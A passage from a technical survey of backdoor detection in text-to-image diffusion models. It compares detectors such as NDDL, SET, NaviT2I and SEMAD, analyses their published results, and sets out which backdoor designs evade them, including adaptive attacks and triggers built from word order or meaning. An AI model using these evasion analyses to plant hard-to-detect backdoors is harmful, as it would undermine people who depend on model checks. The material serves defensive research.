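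A defender who uses the default settings doesn't need any triggered prompts. But Li and colleagues found those settings by comparing results on triggered prompts, and every result comes from one model and one collection of captions. Performance drops sharply around the defaults, so the 95.1% may not carry over to another model without new tuning, and the defender has no triggered prompts to tune with.

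### NDDL: predicting the next step

NDDL also learns from clean prompts, but it doesn't disturb the model. It tracks the cross-attention weights, the latent (the small grid that becomes the picture) and the predicted noise throughout generation. These contain too many numbers to model directly, so NDDL reduces each to a short summary. The counts below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| What NDDL follows | What the summary describes | Numbers per step |
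|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | How concentrated attention is, how complex the maps are, each token's share, and how much the attention heads differ | 94 |
| Latent | Its size, its change since the last step, how sharply that change has turned, and its coarse, medium and fine detail | 24 |
| Predicted noise | Its size, its spread, its change since the last step, and its coarse, medium and fine detail | 24 |

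An attention head is one of several copies of the attention calculation that run side by side in a layer. NDDL measures how concentrated attention is by its entropy, −Σ p · log p, where p is a token's attention weight. Entropy is zero if one token gets all the attention and 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. NDDL rescales the three summaries so that attention, which supplies 94 of the 142 numbers, doesn't outweigh the other two.

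Call the full summary at step t rₜ. A neural network receives rₜ and the step number and predicts how the summary will change:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + predicted change

It learns to do this from clean prompts alone. The error at each step is

E = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d

where d is the number of values in the summary. NDDL averages the errors within short windows, usually of five steps, and takes the highest average as the prompt's suspicion score. Suppose the error is normally 0.02, and a trigger raises it to 0.08 for five steps out of 50. The average over the whole run rises only from 0.02 to 0.026, but the highest window rises fourfold.

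NDDL sets its threshold from the scores of clean prompts, in the same way as NaviT2I.

This approach works only if clean generation is regular enough to predict. In a test of 1,000 clean prompts, the size of the change from step to step followed much the same curve whatever the prompt described. For each attack, a second test compared 500 prompts with and without a trigger, and found that the trigger altered the course of generation. Adding a harmless word would alter it too, so the test needed a comparison with harmless additions to show whether triggers have a distinctive effect.

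### When a disturbance has to show

NDDL's designers give two bounds to explain why prediction errors should reveal a backdoor. They suppose that a clean model follows a normal rule from each step to the next, and that a backdoor adds a disturbance δ to the result. They also suppose that the predictor is never wrong about the normal rule by more than η. Then

error on a clean prompt ≤ η

error on a triggered prompt ≥ ‖δ‖ − η

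The second line has a minus sign because the predictor's error could point in the opposite direction to the disturbance and cancel part of it. The two ranges are certain not to overlap only if ‖δ‖ − η > η, so the disturbance must be more than twice the largest prediction error.

If η is 0.10 and the disturbance is 0.25, every triggered prompt has an error of at least 0.15 and every clean one has at most 0.10. If the disturbance is 0.15, a triggered prompt may have an error as low as 0.05, which is within the clean range. A backdoor with a small enough disturbance can therefore go undetected. It may still be detected if the prediction error is small or points the same way as the disturbance, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

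The value of η is also uncertain. The bound has to hold along the path that a triggered prompt takes, but the predictor was never trained on such a path. Its accuracy on clean prompts doesn't show how accurate it is on triggered ones.

Another bound describes what happens to a disturbance later on:

gap at the next step ≤ L · (gap now) + ‖δ‖

The gap is the difference between the triggered path and the clean one, and L is the largest factor by which the normal rule can multiply that gap at a given step. The designers use this upper bound to argue for examining the whole path, but it doesn't show that a disturbance will build up. If L is 1.1 for ten steps, an early gap of 1 could grow to at most 2.6. If L is 0.8, the gap must shrink to 0.11 or less unless the backdoor adds something new.

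There is a more basic doubt about δ. Rickrolling puts its backdoor in the text encoder, which turns a triggered prompt into roughly the same vectors as a hidden target prompt. The clean U-Net should then draw the target normally, so there might be little disturbance to detect. Yet NDDL caught Rickrolling very well, so something must differ. The imitated vectors may not be close enough to real ones, but the designers don't investigate this.

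### Results on five attacks, and a comparison with STEDF

NDDL's main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five attacks. The attacks were BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling, MasqLoRA (the add-on attack from *When LoRA Betrays*) and STEBA, whose trigger is the phrase "A Object:".

*STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduced STEBA and a detector, STEDF, which relies on two traces of backdoor training. The first is an abnormal concentration of changes in the model's weights. The second is a difference between denoising steps, because only some of them matter much to the backdoor. Pan and colleagues report a best-case detection rate of 99.8%.

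The table shows AUROC in NDDL's test.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.4% | 84.6% | 96.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| EvilEdit | 62.2% | 85.8% | 95.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.2% | 81.9% | 91.8% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling | 61.7% | 86.1% | 89.1% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| STEBA | 51.9% | 73.5% | 80.4% | 89.6% | 97.0% |
| Average | 63.1% | 82.4% | 90.7% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

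NDDL's lead over STEDF was at most 1.5 points except on STEBA, where it was more than 7. STEDF's designers also created STEBA, the attack on which STEDF did worst. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, NDDL led by 14 points on STEBA, but STEDF was slightly better on EvilEdit.

These results for STEDF need some caution. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so the trace in the weights can help decide whether a model has a backdoor but not whether a prompt contains a trigger. In this test, STEDF must have separated triggered prompts from clean ones using the differences between steps, or some adaptation that *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* doesn't describe.

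NDDL's accuracy was between 96.8% and 99%, so it doesn't seem to have SET's problem with the boundary. But it is unusual that accuracy and AUROC are within 1.1 points of each other for every detector and attack in the table's test. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 97.0% would allow an accuracy of about 91%, but NDDL's accuracy on STEBA was 96.8%. Calculating AUROC from the final verdicts instead of the scores would make the two figures equal when the groups are the same size. If something like that happened here, the AUROC figures add almost nothing to the accuracy figures.

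The biggest gap in NDDL's test is that it leaves out IBA, one of the two attacks on which SET's accuracy was lowest. Each of the five triggers tested is a character, phrase or sentence that a person could point to in the prompt, whereas IBA's trigger is word order. NDDL doesn't depend on any single word, so it might detect IBA, but its published results give no evidence either way.

### Why three weak signals work together

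When NDDL used only one of its three summaries, it was hardly better than guessing. The figures below are for BadT2I.

| Summaries used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention | 63.5% |
| Latent | 59.5% |
| Predicted noise | 58.7% |
| Latent and noise | 73.6% |
| Attention and noise | 84.5% |
| Attention and latent | 89.8% |
| All three | 99.0% |

The designers attribute the improvement to the summaries complementing one another, but that doesn't quite explain its size. If the three summaries were independent and their scores followed bell curves, the best way of combining them would raise AUROC from about 62% to about 70%, whereas NDDL reached 99.2%.

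The relations between the summaries must therefore matter more than any one summary alone. In a clean generation, the state of the latent may help predict where attention goes next. A trigger could break that link even if attention and the latent each look normal. NDDL would then detect a mismatch between the two that no single summary shows.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) bases its detection on how consistent the noise predictions are over time. NDDL's weak result with noise alone isn't evidence against this method, because the two measure noise differently.

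Learning the normal rule also helped NDDL, which did worst when it used the raw step-to-step change without a predictor. Giving the predictor the step number improved NDDL further. Accuracy varied little with the choice of sampler, ranging from 97.7% to 99.0% across four common ones.

### Early steps or middle steps

NDDL worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50. The last 20 steps were less useful, and the first 15 were the least useful. SET, by contrast, takes all its measurements in the first five steps.

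The two results are compatible because the detectors measure different things. SET interferes with attention, which should have the largest effect early on, when the prompt most influences the picture. NDDL measures the effect that the trigger produces on its own. Its designers suggest that this effect is still too small in the early steps, and that clean generations vary too much in the late ones.

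SET can produce a result early enough to stop a harmful picture before it takes shape. NDDL adds no U-Net runs, but if it needs data from the middle steps, the model will have completed 30 of its 50 steps before the result is available.

Finding the trigger takes NDDL much longer. It replaces each word of a flagged prompt with several function words, such as "the" or "with", one at a time, and checks how far the score falls. With nine substitutes, a ten-word prompt needs 90 further generations, each run at least to the middle steps. NDDL identified the whole trigger in 98.8% of prompts where it was an invisible character and 89.2% of those where it was the sentence "I like this photo."

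### Testing NDDL on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Most of what NDDL records exists in any diffusion model, so NDDL also works on transformer-based generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, where text and image share attention layers, it records the joint attention weights.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy | Stable Diffusion 3.5, AUROC | PixArt-Alpha, accuracy | PixArt-Alpha, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
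| UFID | 42.2% | 40.1% | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| NaviT2I | 83.8% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| NDDL | 91.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

NDDL was the best of the three on both models but made many more mistakes on them than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its error rate for Rickrolling rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. It identified the whole trigger in 87.5% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 96.0% for Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

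The Stable Diffusion 3.5 test used only Rickrolling, which puts its backdoor in the text encoder, so it doesn't show whether NDDL can detect a backdoor in the transformer itself. Neither transformer test included STEDF, the method that came closest to NDDL on the older models.

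## Which backdoors escape, and which assumption fails

A backdoor's trigger must change something inside the generator to change the picture, but ordinary words do that too. Every detector covered so far therefore relies on the trigger having an unusual influence on whatever the detector measures. A backdoor can escape if its trigger behaves much like an ordinary word or acts somewhere the detector doesn't measure.

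| Detector | Trace it relies on | Backdoor that may lack the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion | A fixed pattern in the starting noise shifts the noise predictions | Any backdoor triggered by the prompt |
| UFID | Pictures stay alike when words are added to the prompt | One that changes only an object, a patch or a style |
| BlackMirror | Something the prompt didn't ask for keeps appearing | One whose pictures still fit the prompt |
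| T2IShield | The words' attention maps grow alike | One that leaves the other words' influence intact |
| AMDET | One hidden vector makes the text encoder's outputs alike | One outside the text encoder |
| DAA | The end marker's attention changes slowly | An object swap that barely disturbs attention |
| NaviT2I | One word changes the network's activity far more than the rest | One triggered by word order or overall meaning |
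| SET | Scaling the attention scores produces an abnormal response | One whose response stays within the clean range |
| NDDL | A denoising step departs from its predicted course | One whose disturbance is smaller than the usual prediction error |

Some entries in the last column are inferred from how the detector works and have not been tested. The entries for SET and NDDL are the vaguest because both detectors look for any departure from clean behaviour, so what they miss depends on how varied clean prompts are. *Backdoor Sentinel*, which compares the noise predictions at neighbouring steps with a clean baseline, should have the same weakness.

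### Targets that change one object, a patch or a style

The assumption of trigger dominance fails for these backdoors. UFID and T2IShield both rely on the trigger overpowering the rest of the prompt, but here the bed, the window and the lamp all appear as requested. When Li and colleagues tested SET against earlier detectors, UFID and both of T2IShield's tests scored below 50% AUROC on EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another. At a fixed threshold, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 1.71% for CDA, the more elaborate of T2IShield's tests, which means it caught only about 1% of EvilEdit's triggered prompts.

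The size of the change in the picture is a poor guide to how hard a backdoor is to detect. A patch may cover only one corner, yet NaviT2I's AUROC was 97.0% for a backdoor that added a patch in response to a single-token trigger and only 85.5% for EvilEdit, which replaced a whole cat with a zebra. The attacks differ in other ways, but a plausible reason for the gap is that many ordinary words change what another word means, while none stamps the same patch on every picture. In a clean model, putting "hot" in front of "dog" replaces an animal with a sausage. A trigger phrase that turns a cat into a zebra works similarly, so it may not stand out.

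NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit was 71.7%. If it wrongly flagged 12% to 17% of clean prompts, as its threshold and other results suggest, it caught 55% to 60% of the triggered ones. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reports 98.5% accuracy for NDDL on the same attack. If that result is reliable, an object swap disturbs the course of generation even when no single word stands out.

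### Triggers made of sentence structure

IBA's word-order trigger breaks the assumption that the trigger is a word or phrase somebody could point to.

Li and colleagues' results show which detectors depend most on a visible trigger. The table compares each detector's average AUROC on the four explicit-trigger attacks (Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit) with its AUROC on IBA.

| Detector | Average on explicit triggers | IBA |
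|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, CDA | 85.2% | 5.5% |
| UFID | 53.8% | 13.7% |
| NaviT2I | 92.5% | 54.9% |
| DAA-S | 88.0% | 78.3% |
| SET | 95.6% | 92.9% |

NaviT2I, which masks one word at a time, drops by 38 points. DAA and SET, which measure the response to the whole prompt, drop much less.

CDA's 5.5% AUROC on IBA is a different kind of failure, because CDA separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 94.5% on IBA but sharply lower it on Rickrolling. A defender could flag both unusually low and unusually high scores, but this would cause more false alarms.

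A detector can rank prompts well and still miss most of the triggered ones. SET's AUROC against IBA was 92.9%, but it probably caught only about a third of IBA's triggered prompts.

### Triggers made of a range of meanings

A backdoor can also respond to a prompt's meaning, however the user words it. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such an attack and reports that existing input-level detectors are much less effective against it. The published tests of SET and NDDL don't include this attack, so no defence paper gives a detection rate for it.

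Several assumptions could fail at once when the trigger is a prompt's meaning. A character check has no odd character to find. Masking one word may not change the meaning enough to deactivate the backdoor, so NaviT2I might detect no outlier. T2IShield's search can't narrow a meaning down to one token.

Such a trigger could get into the clean examples that a detector learns from. If 1% of ordinary prompts have the trigger meaning, about 10 of the 1,000 "clean" prompts that SET uses would activate the backdoor. SET tolerates a few outliers, so 10 might do little harm, but a broader trigger would contaminate more.

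A trigger with a broad meaning is also risky for the attacker, because the more prompts it covers, the more often innocent users will activate the backdoor and perhaps report a strange picture. A narrow meaning avoids this but makes the trigger behave more like a fixed phrase.

### Styles as triggers

A style can be a backdoor's trigger as well as its target. The trigger may be the prompt's writing style or, in a model that starts from an image, that image's visual style.

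*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, which introduces the NaviT2I defense, describes a BadT2I backdoor trained on captions rewritten in the English of the Bible, so that the writing style would act as the trigger. The style triggered the backdoor in only 28.5% of the prompts that used it, and the backdoor also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. The target would therefore have appeared in about one in six ordinary pictures, which is hard to miss. The paper doesn't count this as a successful attack and gives no detection rate for it.

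They suggest that the U-Net takes in text through fairly simple cross-attention and can't easily learn a pattern spread across a whole sentence. This may be true, but an attacker can put the backdoor elsewhere. IBA puts it in the text encoder, which processes how words relate to one another, and this backdoor does respond to sentence structure. The failed experiment is therefore weak evidence that such triggers are impractical in general.

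No published study seems to measure how often detectors catch a visual style used as a trigger. The assumption most likely to fail is that the trigger is one fixed pattern. Elijah and its successors search for a single pattern of numbers to add to the starting noise, but two watercolours can share a style without sharing any pixels. DADet might do better because it looks for the target's effect on the model's early predictions of the image, whatever form the trigger takes. It would still work only if the target made those predictions resemble one another.

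### Slanted or branded pictures that fit the prompt

A backdoor that sets only details the prompt leaves open, such as a doctor's age or sex, produces none of the mismatches between prompt and image that BlackMirror and CLIP scores depend on.

A defender who knew which feature the trigger favors could detect the slant by counting the pictures that show that feature. Suppose the feature normally appears in 5% of pictures and the trigger raises that to 30%, a sixfold increase that is within the range Naseh and colleagues measured for their planted biases. The defender generates 20 pictures from a suspect prompt and raises an alarm if at least 4 show the feature. This test would catch the backdoor 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on 1.6% of clean prompts. But a defender who doesn't know which feature to check might count 100 of them, and would expect between one and two false alarms for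 every clean prompt.

Detectors that measure the model's internals might still catch a slanted backdoor, because its trigger has to influence the doctor's appearance somehow. The published tests of NaviT2I, SET and NDDL don't include this kind of backdoor, so how often they would detect it is unknown.

A model that adds a logo without any trigger, like the one in *Silent Branding Attack*, escapes SET and NDDL because they take their clean examples from the suspect model. If the logo can appear in any picture, they learn to treat it as normal. Input-level detection can't work here because there are no triggered prompts to separate from clean ones. The defender needs to compare the model with a second one or look for repetition across many pictures.

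### Backdoors in add-ons

A defender who checks only the base model will miss a backdoor in a LoRA add-on, because the base model is clean. *When LoRA Betrays* reports that its backdoored add-on, MasqLoRA, produced the target 99.8% of the time.

Once the add-on is loaded, its backdoor is no harder to find than others. On Stable Diffusion XL, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reports accuracies of 98.1% for NDDL, 96.3% for STEDF, 90.7% for NaviT2I and 86.8% for T2IShield. Only UFID did badly, at 65.8%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, T2IShield and DAA also did well on VillanDiffusion, another backdoor in an add-on.

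Harmless add-ons are the bigger problem because many come with an activation word, which the user types to get the new style or character and which is meant to change the picture strongly. This word may look just like a trigger to a detector such as NaviT2I, which could explain why NaviT2I raised false alarms on 26% of the tests with popular add-ons in *TokenScanner*. A defender could exclude the creator's announced activation word, but an attacker could make that word part of the trigger.

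*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a backdoor split between the text encoder and the image network, and reports that it evaded leading detectors. Such backdoors call into question the assumption that a defender can check one component at a time. AMDET, for example, examines only the text encoder.

### Backdoors in a small share of the network

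EvilEdit alters only 2.2% of the model's parameters, all of them in cross-attention. A small change in the weights can still have a large effect on the picture, so size alone doesn't hide a backdoor from detectors that measure its effects. However, a detector could miss the backdoor if it averages over too much of the network or measures the wrong part.

NaviT2I masks a word and adds up the resulting changes in activity over all layers. Suppose masking an ordinary word changes each of 100 layers by 1 unit, while masking the trigger changes 10 layers by 3 units and the rest by 1. The total rises from 100 units to 120, and ordinary variation between words could hide that 20% increase even though the change in the affected layers tripled.

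SET and NDDL measure fewer layers and could miss a local effect. NDDL measures attention in only the first cross-attention layer. It also tracks the predicted noise and the latent, which gives it some protection because a backdoor can't change the picture without changing both. But any change in the prompt's wording changes them too, so detection again depends on whether the backdoor's change is unusual.

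At least one attack confined to part of the U-Net evaded attention-based detectors in its designers' tests. Defence papers provide little evidence on such attacks other than EvilEdit. STEBA, which aims to plant backdoors using fewer resources, may be the closest case. On Stable Diffusion XL, NDDL detected STEBA with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for STEDF, 75.8% for T2IShield and 70.8% for NaviT2I.

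### Attackers who know the detector

Most of the attacks in these tests are older than the detectors that caught them. A harder test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the detector works and tries to avoid it. The DAA and NaviT2I papers report such tests of their own detectors, but no independent group appears to have repeated them.

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew that DAA monitors the end marker's attention, and modified EvilEdit to leave that attention unchanged. DAA-S's AUROC fell from 86.0% to 82.8%, and DAA-I's from 78.6% to 74.3%. The modification weakened the attack more than it weakened detection, cutting the trigger's success rate from 80% to 56%. The quality of ordinary pictures stayed the same.

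Modifying the attack to evade detection may even have reduced how often it succeeds undetected. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the defender accepts false alarms on 10% of clean prompts, DAA-S would catch about 60% of the original attack's successful prompts and 52% of the modified attack's. But the modified attack succeeds less often, so out of 100 attempts it would produce the target undetected about 27 times, compared with about 32 for the original.

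This result is encouraging, but it covers only one modification of one attack. EvilEdit was already among the attacks that DAA detected least well, so modifying it could reduce detection less than modifying Rickrolling could have. An attacker with more time could try many modifications and keep the one that best balanced attack success against the risk of detection.

NaviT2I's designers considered three ways around their detector:

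- Spreading the trigger over several tokens. A sentence trigger lowered AUROC by about 7 points but didn't defeat the detector.
- Using a trigger with no particular word, such as the biblical writing style. The attack itself failed.
- Training the backdoor specifically to avoid the changes in activity that NaviT2I measures. The designers report that NaviT2I remained effective.

NaviT2I's designers left sentence-structure triggers out of their tests because suitable sentences are rare in image captions. Li and colleagues later tested such triggers using the IBA attack, and NaviT2I did little better than guessing. IBA was not designed specifically to defeat NaviT2I, so this wasn't strictly an adaptive test, but it was harder than any test the designers published.

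There is even less evidence for the 2026 detectors. The introduction to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* lists adaptive settings among the conditions under which SET outperformed other detectors, but the paper doesn't describe an adaptive test. The NDDL paper doesn't report one either. To evade SET, an attacker who knew about it would have to keep 125 measurements normal at once. To evade NDDL, the attacker would have to keep the relations between attention, latent and noise intact. Both tasks seem difficult, but attackers have evaded earlier detectors that also seemed difficult to evade.

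### Traces on clean prompts

All the escapes described so far depend on the assumption that a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, challenge this assumption for backdoors in the text encoder. They trained a Rickrolling backdoor to make pictures black and white whenever the prompt contained the character 6. Without that trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture, because the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to draw in black and white.

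Chen and Zhu call this semantic drift and measure it with a pair of tests named SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift). One test compares how a clean encoder and the suspect encoder represent the same prompt x:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x))

Here f is the encoder's output and cos is the cosine similarity. The drift is 0 if the two outputs point in the same direction and 0.1 if their similarity is 0.9. The other test generates a picture with each encoder from the same starting noise and subtracts the clean picture's CLIP score from the suspect's. A negative result means the suspect encoder's picture matches the prompt less well than the clean one.

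Researchers compared 120 prompts close to the attacker's target with 120 neutral ones. None contained the trigger. For the black-and-white backdoor, the prompts near the target combined 20 subjects with 6 descriptions such as "grayscale photo", and their average drift was 9.4 times that of the neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that blurred pictures and only 1.5 for one that added a dog.

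The pictures followed the same pattern. With the black-and-white backdoor, CLIP scores for prompts near the target fell by as much as 0.10 from their usual value of about 0.30, a drop of a third, while scores for neutral prompts hardly changed. The average difference between the two groups was statistically significant (t = −3.61). But if the test used all 120 prompts in each group, the gap was only about half a standard deviation, so a single picture would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

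For the dog backdoor, the average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered. At the fifth percentile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for neutral ones. But at the first percentile, the neutral prompts did slightly worse, so the gap at the fifth is hardly evidence of damage.

### Why the damage gathers around the target

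Chen and Zhu's explanation starts from the two aims of backdoor training. It pulls triggered prompts towards the target's place in the encoder's output, and it tries to keep clean prompts where they were. The target itself stays roughly in place, but prompts around it have to shift to make room. For a prompt that differs from the target prompt x₀ by a small amount δ, the shift is approximately

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J · δ

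where Δf is the suspect encoder's output minus the clean encoder's, and J is a matrix that describes how quickly this shift changes as the wording moves away from the target. If Δf(x₀) is small and J is large, the target prompt looks fine while its neighbours don't.

Measurements of the style backdoors fit this account. The shift changed faster near the target than elsewhere, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. Style backdoors disturb more prompts than object backdoors do, possibly because a style such as black and white can apply to any subject.

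Ordinary quality checks miss the damage because they average over all kinds of prompts. If 1% of the test prompts are for the affected style and the CLIP scores for those prompts fall by 0.10, the average falls by only 0.001.

Drift also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Chen and Zhu found a similar pattern with Nightshade, which poisons training data so that a model draws the wrong thing for an ordinary word. But they found almost no loss of picture quality with textual inversion, which learns a vector for one new token and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged.

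### Using drift to find a backdoor

SEMAD might reveal a backdoor's target even if the defender has no triggered prompt. Running a text encoder takes much less compute than generating images, so the defender could measure drift for thousands of styles and objects, then look closely at those with the most. Chen and Zhu also argue that editing out the trigger, as T2IShield does, leaves the drift around the target in place, though they give no experimental results for this.

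SEMAD isn't yet a detector, because Chen and Zhu set no threshold and report no detection rates. It also needs a clean copy of the encoder, and a defender who has one can often use a simpler method. If the suspect model is supposed to use a standard encoder, comparing the two files will reveal any change, and replacing the suspect encoder with the standard one will remove the backdoor.

Drift would be most useful when somebody has a legitimate reason to retrain the encoder, but the evidence is weakest for that case. Chen and Zhu included a harmlessly retrained encoder, but trained it on general captions and tested it on general prompts. An artist who retrained an encoder on black-and-white photographs might also cause drift around that style. Without a test of that case, a defender can't tell whether drift comes from a backdoor or from ordinary customisation.

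The method also can't find backdoors outside the encoder. VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit leave the encoder unchanged, so the encoder's drift would be exactly zero. Similar damage might exist in a poisoned U-Net, but Chen and Zhu leave that for future work.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

A better detector might still catch a backdoor that existing ones miss. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that classifiers, the models that assign labels to inputs, can contain undetectable backdoors. "Undetectable" here means that no test could find the backdoor in a realistic amount of computing time unless it also solved a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

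Any classifier can be backdoored so that a defender with black-box access, who can only choose inputs and see the labels, can't distinguish it from the original. The two versions differ on some inputs, but finding one would take the defender far too long. This result doesn't cover defenders who can read the model.

The other result covers white-box access, but only for certain simple networks. These have a layer of random features that the trainer draws at the start and never adjusts. The trainer hides the backdoor in this draw, and the defender can't tell the draw from an honest one, even with the complete network and its training data.

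No published proof appears to extend either result to diffusion models. The black-box argument doesn't seem to depend on the output being a label, so a version for image generators is plausible. The white-box proof is much harder to transfer, because it depends on a layer that stays random, and training adjusts nearly all the layers of a diffusion model.

Most of the detectors described here could still work even if the proof were successfully extended. The proof concerns model-level detection, in which the defender has the model but has never seen a working trigger. UFID, DAA, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL also get the triggered prompt, and the theorem doesn't rule out that an active backdoor leaves a visible trace.

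## Why published detection rates disagree and what they mean in use

The same detector can look nearly perfect in one published test and useless in another, even against the same attack. Three tests overlap enough to compare: the DAA test by Wang and colleagues, the SET test by Li and colleagues, and the NDDL test in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. Each compared a new detector with older ones, and the table shows AUROC for some of the older ones. The NDDL test reports T2IShield as a single detector without specifying whether the figures are for FTT or CDA.

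| Detector | Attack | DAA test | SET test | NDDL test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | VillanDiffusion | 99.4% | 99.9% | Not tested |
| UFID | Rickrolling | 98.3% | 37.4% | 61.7% |
| UFID | BadT2I | 70.1% | 28.7% | 71.4% |
| T2IShield, FTT | Rickrolling | 99.98% | 99.9% | 86.1% |
| T2IShield, CDA | BadT2I | 50.3% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| T2IShield, CDA | IBA | 81.5% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | Not tested | 70.8% | 95.5% |

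Random sampling of prompts explains very little of this disagreement. With 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, a new sample would rarely move an AUROC by more than about 4 points. The choice of backdoored models probably matters more, because each result comes from only a few. Wang and colleagues measured DAA-S on ordinary EvilEdit backdoors twice, and got 80.2% in their main comparison and 86.0% in the baseline for their adaptive attack.

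### Differences that the set-ups can explain

| | DAA test | SET test | NDDL test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Clean prompts | Triggered prompts with the trigger removed | Other MS-COCO captions | DiffusionDB prompts |
| Prompts on which the trigger failed | Removed | No filter described | No filter described |
| BadT2I's target | Object swap | Probably a patch or a style | Not specified |

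The DAA and SET tests used the same model version, so the version can't explain any gap between their results. It probably matters little for the NDDL test either, since NaviT2I's designers measured average AUROCs of 96.3% on version 1.4 and 97.0% on version 1.5.

Pairing each triggered prompt with the same prompt minus its trigger doesn't change AUROC on average, because AUROC compares random triggered prompts with random clean ones. The choice of clean prompts matters only if the two groups would differ even without the trigger. For Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, Li and colleagues drew captions at random and put triggers into half of them, so the comparison is fair. For EvilEdit, all the triggered prompts mentioned a cat but the clean ones were random captions, which could raise or lower any detector's AUROC.

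Differences in BadT2I's target explain some of the disagreement about that attack. All four attention-based detectors scored higher in the SET test than in the DAA test (FTT by 12 points, DAA-I by 27, DAA-S by 36 and CDA by 50), while UFID scored 41 points lower. When several detectors' scores change together, the backdoor itself is the likely cause. But a patch target can't account for all of CDA's rise. In NaviT2I's tests, which used the same model and caption collection, CDA's AUROC on a BadT2I patch backdoor was 62.1%, compared with 99.8% in the SET test. A style target might account for more of the rise.

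Removing failed triggers could explain why NaviT2I's AUROC on EvilEdit was 85.5% in its designers' test and only 70.8% in the SET test. The two tests used the same model, caption collection and trigger phrase, but only NaviT2I's designers removed the failures. Suppose again that a detector scores 50% on failed triggers. EvilEdit's trigger worked 80% of the time for Wang and colleagues and 61.1% of the time for Lin and colleagues. Including the failures would then lower NaviT2I's AUROC to

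0.8 × 85.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 78.4%

with the first success rate, and to 71.7% with the second. The filter could therefore account for anything from half of the gap to nearly all of it.

Another group of differences may arise because the NDDL test seems to have calculated AUROC from final verdicts instead of scores. The results for Rickrolling fit that suspicion well:

| Detector | SET test, AUROC | SET test, accuracy | NDDL test, AUROC | NDDL test, accuracy |
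|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (FTT in the SET test) | 99.9% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.0% |

The two tests' AUROC figures differ by 11 to 14 points, but their accuracy figures differ by less than half a point. The underlying results may be the same but reported differently. The close accuracy figures could still be a coincidence, particularly for T2IShield, since CDA's accuracy in the SET test was 98.4%.

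### Gaps that remain

None of this explains UFID's results on Rickrolling. UFID should do worse when a trigger only adds a style than when it replaces the whole prompt, but the SET test, where UFID scored 37.4%, probably used a trigger that replaces the whole prompt. FTT scored 99.9% on the same backdoor, and in the NaviT2I paper's tests it scored 95.4% when Rickrolling replaced the whole image and 50.3% when it changed the style. A faulty copy of UFID is also an unlikely explanation, because UFID scored 99.9% on VillanDiffusion in the SET test.

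Calculating AUROC from UFID's verdicts would explain only part of its 61.7% in the NDDL test. UFID's F1 score in the DAA test was 81.8%, which corresponds to an accuracy between 78% and 85% with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. An AUROC based on verdicts would have equaled that accuracy, which accounts for less than 21 of the 37 points between the two tests. UFID's threshold may also have suited the NDDL prompts badly, which would lower a verdict-based AUROC further.

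NaviT2I's 95.5% on EvilEdit in the NDDL test is surprisingly high. The NDDL paper used the same trigger phrase as the NaviT2I paper, "beautiful cat", and describes no filter for failed triggers, so its result should be below the 85.5% that the NaviT2I paper reported. Calculating AUROC from verdicts would normally lower the result as well. Prompts from DiffusionDB differ from photo captions, but it isn't obvious why that would help NaviT2I so much on this attack.

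The choice of prompts may well explain why detection rates for IBA disagree. Wang and colleagues made clean prompts by removing trigger words, but IBA's trigger is a word order, so there are no words to remove. Their one example of a clean counterpart has the same words in a different order. Li and colleagues explain how they chose prompts for the other four attacks but not for IBA, so differences in sentence form could have affected every detector's result.

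### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

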